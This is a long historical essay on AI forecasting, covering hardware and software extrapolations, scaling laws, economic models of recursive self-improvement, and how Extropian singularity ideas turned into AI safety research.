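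He favored building a machine that learned as a child does, and did not expect people to write the necessary software by hand. For over a decade, a team had been entering facts and rules of thumb into CYC, a huge knowledge base meant to give computers common sense. He thought such systems might be useful but would not convince skeptics. A machine that learned like a child would need the brain's learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a rich supply of sensory input. He thought cameras, microphones and robot limbs could easily provide the sensory input.

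The initial structure worried him more. If each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers would have to discover thousands of them. But the evidence suggested that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part learned to respond to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Moravec made a related argument from genome size. An insect's genome is large enough to specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand neurons. The human genome contains only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, which means that much of the brain's detail has to come from something other than genes.

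Bostrom guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. The usual way to train artificial networks was backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the correct answer and works backward to find how much each connection contributed to the error. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time grew dramatically with network size. It also required someone to supply the correct answers. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, though he thought it would need other rules too.

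His guess that researchers would know enough by 2012 therefore depended on neuroscience. He had no trend for this part, and in his 2000 postscript he remarked that software progress was harder to quantify than hardware progress. There was no breakthrough in AI when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure for the brain. This is consistent with Moravec's thesis, because AI researchers didn't have that computer, but it rules out the idea that AI would soon follow once enough hardware existed anywhere in the world.

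### Lanier and Allen on software

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thought the forecasters had confused ideal computers with real ones. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) argued that software hardly improved as computers got faster, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. He blamed this mainly on brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", so one small error can stop a whole system, and programmers spend more and more effort making old and new code work together.

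He also argued that problems grow as computers improve. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files. His new one was much faster in every way, but had so many more files that indexing took all night. Suppose a task takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for *n* files. If the number of files and the speed of the computer both double, the task takes four times as many steps and twice as long. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law would speed up computers enough to overcome such problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone worked on maintaining computers.

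Some software had improved faster than hardware. A 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, *Designing a Digital Future*, described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. But this was a precisely defined mathematical problem, while Lanier was mostly complaining about large programs made of many parts. He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved.

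Kurzweil answered that Lanier had ignored his plan to develop the software by reverse engineering the brain. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he allowed about ten years for this after $1,000 could buy hardware as powerful as the brain. His forecast therefore depended on neuroscientists making steady progress.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed that assumption, arguing that science doesn't advance exponentially. Important discoveries arrive irregularly and sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled. Allen and Greaves also described a "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make progress. They argued that copying the brain without understanding it would not avoid this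 problem. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they noted that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how the parts work together.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides the argument according to three possible sources of the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a copy of a brain, or something equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objected that they offered no measurements. Slow, irregular progress could still be enough in 34 years, so the argument depends on how fast progress is and how much is needed, neither of which anyone had estimated.

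In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since the article cited only his 2001 essay. This is a fair criticism of the article, but it doesn't address the pace of brain science. A better response to the complexity brake is the evidence Bostrom and Moravec gave in 1998. If a fairly simple learning process produces most of the brain's complexity, engineers may be able to imitate that process without understanding everything it produces.

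### What happened when networks grew

The breakthrough came in 2012, the year Bostrom had guessed for neuroscience, but it came from the method he had doubted. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network of 650,000 artificial neurons trained by backpropagation. It learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs and identified objects in new ones with far fewer errors than its competitors. They used some newer training techniques, but the basic learning rule had been well known since the 1980s. They trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games, so Clemmensen had been right about the value of specialized chips.

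Language models later removed most of Bostrom's other objection. These networks learn to predict the next word in a text. The text already contains the right answer, so they can learn by backpropagation from almost anything people have written, without anyone having to label it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into AI systems, which helps at first but later holds the systems back. In his view, general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually overtake these systems. His examples were chess, go, speech and vision. Three of these were also Moravec's, so Hanson's complaint about selective evidence applies to Sutton too. Go is only a partial answer to Duch, because the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016 needed a new method as well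 as more power. It combined search with networks that had learned to evaluate positions.

Language is a better test, because it was one of the areas in which knowledge had seemed to be the obstacle. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as they increased its size, its training text and the computing used to train it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues revised the relationship in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula is:

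*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*L* measures the model's average error. *N* is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and *D* is the number of tokens, or words and pieces of words, in the training text. The first term is the error that remains however good the model is, because language is partly unpredictable. The second is the error added by using too small a model, and the third is the error added by training it on too little text. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so computing power limits how far anyone can reduce the second and third terms together.

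DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. By the formula, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its error and its shortage of text adds 0.25, bringing the total to 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Its size adds 0.08 and its limited text adds 0.16, bringing the total to 1.94, and it outperformed Gopher on most tests. Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted the data and got different constants, so the exact sizes of these terms are uncertain.

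The formula helps settle the argument between Hanson and Moravec. A model needs more computing to absorb more text, so knowledge and computing power are not alternative limits here. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens come to roughly five terabytes, about the scale of the accumulated knowledge that Moravec thought a mind would need. But the returns diminish quickly. Halving both of the reducible terms takes nearly 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as much text, or about 90 times the computing. This resembles Vinge's half-serious rule, in which enormous increases in hardware bring only modest gains. The formula also predicts only errors on text, not which abilities a model will have.

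### How much came from better methods?

Allen's critics had lacked measurements of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reduce the computing needed for a given result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, provided one, using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That is an almost threefold reduction each year. Even so, the paper found that growth in computing had contributed more than better methods to the overall improvement.

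That study measured how well models predicted text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a broader measure, a single scale that combined results from different tests. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The researchers used models that had taken several tests to place all the models and tests on the same scale. They then examined how much computing it took to reach a given point on the scale in different years. Their estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than the earlier ones, but broadly consistent with them.

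These figures can't be separated cleanly from hardware, so they are weaker evidence against Lanier than they seem. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. By testing the main innovations on small models and adding others from the literature, they could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the basis of modern language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power used.

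Suppose that two designs perform equally well at a small scale, but the old one's error falls as *C*<sup>−0.04</sup> and the new one's as *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is computing power as a multiple of that scale. To match the new design, the old one needs *C*<sup>1.25</sup>, which is *C*<sup>0.25</sup> times as much. At 10,000 times the starting scale, the old design needs 10 times as much computing power as the new one, and at 100 million times, it needs 100 times as much. A researcher with a small computer would see little reason to prefer the new design.

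This supports Moravec in a way he did not argue for in 1998. Limited hardware can keep a better method from working and keep researchers from noticing that it is better. This also supports Duch, since a company that had spent the same money on LSTMs would have wasted most of it.

Economists have since tried to estimate the production function that Hanson asked for. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data on research staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers and computers could substitute for each other in one version of their model, but not in a version that allowed for the growing size of the most important experiments. In that second version, extra researchers would add little without extra machines. The data don't settle which version is right, so Moravec's example of ten researchers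 is still as hard to evaluate as it was in 1998.

Moravec was right that AI had been short of computing power, and so had the fields that Hanson thought might be exceptions. But the forecasters did not foresee that language models would get their knowledge from text that millions of people had put online for other reasons, and nobody could have predicted from hardware trends when that text would become available. Lanier's complaints still apply to much conventional software, but developers avoided those problems by training neural networks instead of specifying every behavior in code. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, but they were wrong that engineers would have to wait for it. Language models can now write programs and prove theorems, although nobody has a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

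Moravec and Bostrom based their dates on a growing supply of computing and a fixed requirement, but better methods keep lowering the amount of computing needed for any given task. If computing per dollar doubles every two years while the computing needed for a task halves every eight months, the cost of that computing halves every six months. Even this calculation is too simple, because Gundlach and colleagues' results show that how fast the requirement falls depends partly on how much computing researchers already have.

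## Would faster computers keep speeding up their own improvement?

Moravec and Bostrom extrapolated a trend that human engineers had produced. If machines took over the engineering, faster computers would design their successors sooner, and the doubling time itself would shrink. Good described this feedback in 1965 but gave no rates. Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996 supplied rates, working mainly from the trend in hardware. In both of their models, computing power becomes infinite within a finite time.

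### Two years, one year, six months

In the opening lines of "Staring into the Singularity", reposted by Papworth (2005) in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Yudkowsky asks "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" If computing speed doubles every two years of research, and AIs that think as fast as people take over the work, the first doubling would take them two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research would take one calendar year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

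In a passage that Hanson quoted in 1998, Yudkowsky expected computers to reach human equivalence around 2035 if progress continued at the old rate. He wrote that four years later computing power "goes to infinity". Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, so the word fits this prediction literally, though Vinge had intended it as an analogy.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already made a similar argument that also took account of money. Solomonoff was an American researcher who had worked since the 1950s on how machines can learn general rules from data. He treated human and artificial computer scientists as one community of size *c*, where 1 is the size of the human community at the start. A dollar buys an amount of computing *x*, which also starts at 1, and society spends money on artificial researchers at a rate *R*. His model has two equations:

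d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The community grows as fast as spending and prices allow, and computing gets cheaper in proportion to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years, his estimate of the pace in 1985. Together the equations give:

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2 + *R*

The squared term causes the runaway. Once *c* is large, doubling the community makes it grow about four times as fast, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*. Solomonoff gave this time as 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Solving the equation gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the runaway by only about 17 years.

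Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 artificial computer scientists would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would reduce this to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" around 2036. He expected at least hundredfold growth in those last eleven years rather than infinite growth, because infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid. He also assumed that the software would be ready, though he considered a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and thought it might be one to fifty years away.

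### When each doubling is harder than the last

Both models assume that every doubling takes the same amount of research. It may take more, since engineers tend to make the easiest improvements first. Suppose that each doubling needs *k* times as much research as the one before. The machines are also twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If the first takes *T* years and *k* is below 2, the total time for all of them is:

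*T* + *T*(*k*/2) + *T*(*k*/2)<sup>2</sup> + … = *T*/(1 − *k*/2)

With *T* = 2 years, the formula gives these results:

| *k* | First four doublings (years) | Total for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | no limit |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | no limit |

At *k* = 2, the problem gets harder exactly as fast as the machines get quicker, so growth is ordinary exponential growth. Above 2, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. This *k* measures difficulty, so a low value favors a runaway, whereas a high value does in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Whether hardware can drive its own explosive growth therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, which neither Solomonoff nor Yudkowsky had estimated.

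### The Extropians' debate

Hanson pressed this point on the Extropians' email list in September 1998, in posts that Finney and colleagues collected. He began with Vinge's idea that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He saw two problems with this idea if progress means growth in world output. First, growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, up to about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth.

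The economy's early acceleration shows that growth can speed up without faster thinkers, but faster thinkers could still make a difference. The weak effect of computers is a better objection. Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, tried to answer it by suggesting that computers were still too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter. If computers had problem-solving methods as good as people's, and their combined power grew to thousands, millions and then billions of times that of humanity, he found it plausible that humanity's ability to solve problems would grow by a similar factor.

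Hanson replied that even on this view, total computing power would double only about every two years at present rates, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That growth would still be extraordinary, since an economy growing 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. But Vinge's hard takeoff requires the growth rate itself to rise, and Finney's argument implies a constant rate.

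Finney also thought that laboratories might produce ideas faster than society could absorb them, so some people would race ahead while others held back. Hanson said this had long been normal, because there had always been more ideas than anyone could use. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he had based his own forecast on investment instead of processor speed. He argued that impatience normally limits how much people invest, but that a sufficiently productive technology could move the economy into a faster mode, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. Based on historical trends, he thought this might happen in about 150 years.

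On September 18 Hanson turned to Yudkowsky's essay, which he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. He found it unclear whose thinking was supposed to determine how fast computers improved. If it was all of humanity's, computers should have improved faster as the population tripled after 1930, and they had not. If it was hardware researchers', the doubling time should have fallen as their numbers grew. Hanson doubted that it had, and asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

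Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and he agreed that as a scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". But he considered it pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He based these estimates on confidence in his own ability, which Hanson had no way to check.

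Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that the feedback had already begun. Engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that they could have designed the current chips without the previous ones. Letting computers come up with the ideas too was the obvious next step, but he saw no reason why it should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

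### How hard has each doubling become?

Economists later produced the figures Hanson had asked for. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The doubling time had stayed at about two years, so Hanson was right that more researchers had not shortened it.

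These figures also give a rough estimate of *k*. Their data run from 1971 to 2014, a span of 43 years, or about 21.5 doublings. If the effort per doubling rose 18-fold over that period, it rose by a factor of 18<sup>1/21.5</sup>, or about 1.14, with each doubling. With *k* = 1.14 and *T* = 2, the formula gives a total of 4.7 years. They made no such claim, but this arithmetic on their result suggests that research on chips has been getting harder much more slowly than it would have to for the runaway argument to fail.

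The estimate assumes that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress, an assumption Hanson had questioned. If twice the effort speeds up progress by a factor of only √2, or 1.41, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, then the problem must have become harder by a factor of about 1.07 per doubling to match the same history. Each doubling would take 1.07/1.41, or 76 percent, as long as the last. Diminishing returns of this kind would delay the runaway, which would take about eight years in total, but would not prevent it.

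Sullivan's point about design tools is harder to dismiss. Bloom and colleagues measured how much effort researchers put in, but not how much computers helped them. If that help grew, each doubling took more than 1.14 times as much work as the one before. But for *k* to reach 2, each doubling in computer power would have had to make researchers about 75 percent more productive, and so more than 100,000 times as productive over 21.5 doublings.

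### Factories and experiments

The larger problem is that the formula includes only thinking time. With *k* = 1, the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours, far less time than it takes to manufacture a chip, let alone build a factory for it. If three-quarters of the original two years is research that machines can speed up, and the other six months is construction and testing that they can't, the first three doublings take 2, 1.25 and 0.875 years, and the interval never falls below six months. Ten doublings take about eight years instead of four. Growth eventually becomes four times as fast as before but remains exponential, as Sullivan expected.

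Machines might also learn to build factories faster, but they would have to speed up every slow step to keep the interval between doublings shrinking. The size of atoms and the energy needed for computing would also end the series at some finite speed, possibly long before the factories stopped getting faster. These limits matter less in the early stages, because the first ten doublings would multiply computing power by about a thousand.

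Yudkowsky later replaced the doubling argument with a more general question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he described the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A mind can use its thinking power to obtain more computers, faster ones or better algorithms, each of which gives it more thinking power to reinvest. Whether improvement keeps accelerating depends on how large the return is. He discussed what the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the history of chess programs might imply about the size of this return.

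### Could software improve without more hardware?

By 2025 most of the debate concerned software, which can be improved without building factories. AI systems might improve their own algorithms for years on existing computers. But AI systems doing research need computers to run experiments as well as to think, and if the number of machines is fixed, the experiments could become the bottleneck.

Whether they would depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments, perhaps by picking the most promising ones or learning more from small ones. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that researchers and computers initially contribute equally to research, and that AI then multiplies the supply of researchers by a thousand while the computers for experiments stay the same. A standard production function gives these results:

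| Elasticity of substitution | Total research increases by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 (researchers easily replace experiments) | 266 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 (every idea needs its own experiment) | 1 |

Below 1, adding researchers helps only up to a ceiling. At 0.5 the ceiling is a factor of two, so a million times as many researchers would achieve barely more than a thousand times as many. One of Whitfill and Wu's two models of AI companies gives a value below 1, and the other gives a value above it. This matters in practice because experiments use most of the computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs.

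Some better algorithms also need more computing to work well, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system's capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing used for training. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000, but improving *A* further does nothing unless *T* also increases. Nobody claims that AI is this extreme, but the example shows how rapid progress in algorithms could suddenly stall.

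Progress can also stall if AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The whole process becomes just under twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, so they expect "growth spurts" rather than one smooth acceleration.

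### Is the feedback strong enough?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and eight other economists reject that inference. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. AI could do all the research without meeting this condition if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

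One test traces a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output for a 1 percent change in its input. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of these elasticities, adjusted for ideas becoming harder to find, is greater than 1.

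To estimate the steps, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the common scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues described. On past data, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both had been growing about threefold a year. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which requires each point to increase effort by about 15 percent.

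Nobody has measured that increase directly, but Cunningham and colleagues estimated it by spreading the roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9 percent per point, which means the feedback was a little over half as strong as it would need to be to reach the threshold. Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress, but only as long as companies keep adding people and computers.

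The estimate is uncertain. Employees reported the fourfold gain, and the economists consider it very likely too high. A broader survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4 percent per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has grown only threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the feedback would already be strong enough.

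In a research note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed shortages of data, experiments and computing as reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They also could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled an economy in which AI does all software research. In their model, progress in one field also helps research in others, and a richer economy funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. This is compatible with the estimate of 9 percent, which describes the partial automation of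 2025 and 2026. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which Cunningham and colleagues could not confirm was coming. If there are bottlenecks, the result holds only if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

A feedback loop that runs through the economy also depends on customers. If AI companies earn more as their systems improve, they can buy more chips and improve the systems again. The Australian economist John Quiggin asked whether people would keep spending more on computing as it became cheaper. He first raised the question after reading Kurzweil, in the Crooked Timber blog post *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005).

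Quiggin accepted that computing might become a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and described two possible results. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, in which case their contribution to growth would shrink to nothing. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, and each would then begin to improve as fast as computers do. This had already happened in communications, where the rate of technical progress had jumped from 4 or 5 percent a year to 70 percent around 1990. He thought that a few years of 70 percent growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant, even if that growth fell short of Kurzweil's singularity.

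The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more of it people buy when the price falls. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is 1 and their spending stays the same. At an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more, so ten halvings of the price increase their spending 32-fold. At 0.5, ten halvings reduce their spending to one thirty-second of its original level. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because growth of around 3 percent a year would continue only if the elasticity stayed very close to 1.

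Quiggin then suggested that it might stay there because many problems may be like weather forecasting, where steady improvements require exponential growth in computing. Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint describes almost the same relationship, but Quiggin used it to explain how computers could keep improving exponentially while the economy grew at its usual pace. In *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), he judged that the elasticity had so far been a little above 1. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but thought that even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

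In October 2026 he republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle that compared superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. He posted it again in November and applied the argument to AI companies. The price of using AI was falling and demand was growing fast, but he asked whether demand would grow fast enough to pay for the data centers. If AI transformed coding and mathematics but left most other work largely unchanged, he expected investors to lose most of their money and construction to stop. He found this "a bit more plausible" than AI taking over the economy, though he said no one could tell for sure.

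Quiggin's objection is strongest against forecasts that need ever more hardware, since someone has to pay for it. It is weaker against forecasts of rapid software improvement on computers that companies already own. The elasticity also changes with what computers can do. A machine that could do most people's jobs would have far more buyers than one that only wrote programs. Past demand for computing therefore can't show whether improvement would keep accelerating, because that acceleration would change the demand.

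## How did the idea pass from transhumanists to AI safety researchers?

Many of the people who argued about these forecasts in the 1990s knew each other through a magazine and an email list. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988. The title meant the opposite of entropy, and More's principles for the Extropian movement included "dynamic optimism". The movement's email list followed in 1991. Bostrom, Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all posted to it and later worked on the risks of advanced AI.

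In 1991, an Extropian who called himself Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) narrowed the term to activists who worked to bring the singularity about for everyone's benefit and who regarded it as a secular, non-mystical event. Kurzweil's 2005 definition was broader and covered anyone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life.

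Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted a movement that was more academic than the Extropians' and open to people who were not libertarians. On March 23, 1998, Bostrom emailed the Extropians' list to announce the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, which carried Moravec's paper on hardware and the brain. In 2002 the journal, by then renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which classified the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. One of them was a badly programmed superintelligence.

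### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, by any method that might work. He explained why in a series of blog posts in 2008. According to *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, his argument in 1997 went roughly like this:

1. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth the same, so this possibility has no bearing on what anyone should do.
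2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
3. Humans have argued about the question for so long that answering it probably takes a smarter mind.
4. Building that mind is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is. If it wiped out humanity, that would be because wiping out humanity was right.

The argument depends on the assumption that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then feel bound to do it. Yudkowsky later saw that he had never defended this assumption. A machine could be far better than people at achieving goals and still have no reason to share human goals. He had also been in a hurry, because he feared that nanotechnology weapons might arrive before superintelligence.

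The same reasoning appears in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 post to the Extropians' list. Its writer argued that either life has meaning or it doesn't, and asked whether it would be so horrible "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater".

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on July 27, 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute, now called MIRI, says on its website that its original goal was to accelerate progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

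Yudkowsky's doubts began that same year with what he considered a minor flaw. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled noticing that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life turned out to be meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was probably one of them. Yudkowsky did not want him to regret his generosity, so he began to work out how a programmer could give an AI a backup morality. He thought his reasons for starting mattered much less than the practice, which made him think about morality in technical detail for the first time.

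Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. But according to his *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he still regarded the subject as a contingency plan and meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 proposals and realized what they would have done if they had worked. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, wrote that he had once thought the singularity "invulnerable" because it would be too smart to go wrong. After reviewing the proposals, he concluded that he did not know how to build a safe AI and had to stop until he did.

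This account of his conversion is his own, written about six years afterwards. He warned that he did not trust his memory of the 1997 argument, and he found his old writings too painful to reread. The institute's tax filings are compatible with his account, in which safety was part of the plan for two years before it became the main problem. In the filings for 2000 to 2006, the institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file these forms after the year has ended, and by the end of 2000 he had already had his first doubts.

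### From hope to urgency

After this change, the hardware improvements that had seemed to bring something good closer meant that there was less time to prepare. In December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research on making people smarter, but that nobody was paying enough attention to support it, "and Moore's Law goes on ticking".

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), that more computing power makes it easier to build AI by brute force, using methods that nobody fully understands, but does not obviously help make the result safe. Suppose that AI needs twenty more doublings of computing power and that learning to make it safe takes thirty years. Safety researchers would then finish ten years before AI arrives if computing power doubles every two years, but ten years after if it doubles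 every year.

Bostrom had meanwhile argued that there was little reason to hurry. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) pointed out that a civilization spread across the galaxies could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would take up at most about 1 percent of that time. On a utilitarian view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay that long, and a few decades of extra caution would sacrifice almost nothing. This holds only if one counts the lives of people who might never exist as heavily as those of people alive now, who would lose a great deal by waiting.

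Yudkowsky's deadline also depends on an assumption, namely that faster computers don't help with safety. Shane Legg, a machine learning researcher from New Zealand, disputed a version of this in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post. He thought that anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race, and its work would then make no difference. Legg summed up his own position, which another commenter quoted in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do intellectual tasks about as well as people.)

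Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added later, because it ruled out many designs from the start. He thought nobody could see what the problem required while also watching rivals. Legg has so far been right about the race. MIRI never built an AGI, and it now says that the safety problem is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build one. It is still unknown whether the people racing to build the first powerful system can make it safe enough, as Legg hoped.

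### Oxford, the Summits and DeepMind

Bostrom brought the subject into a university in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Sandberg joined him there, and the two published their roadmap for whole brain emulation through the institute. It also sponsored *Overcoming Bias*, the blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in 2008. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes the field between 2000 and 2012 as closely tied to transhumanism, with the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn among its main funders.

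The Singularity Institute reached a wider public through the Singularity Summit, a conference it helped to found. The first Summit took place at Stanford in 2006, and its speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who was skeptical of Kurzweil's forecasts. Later Summits covered robotics and regenerative medicine as well as AI.

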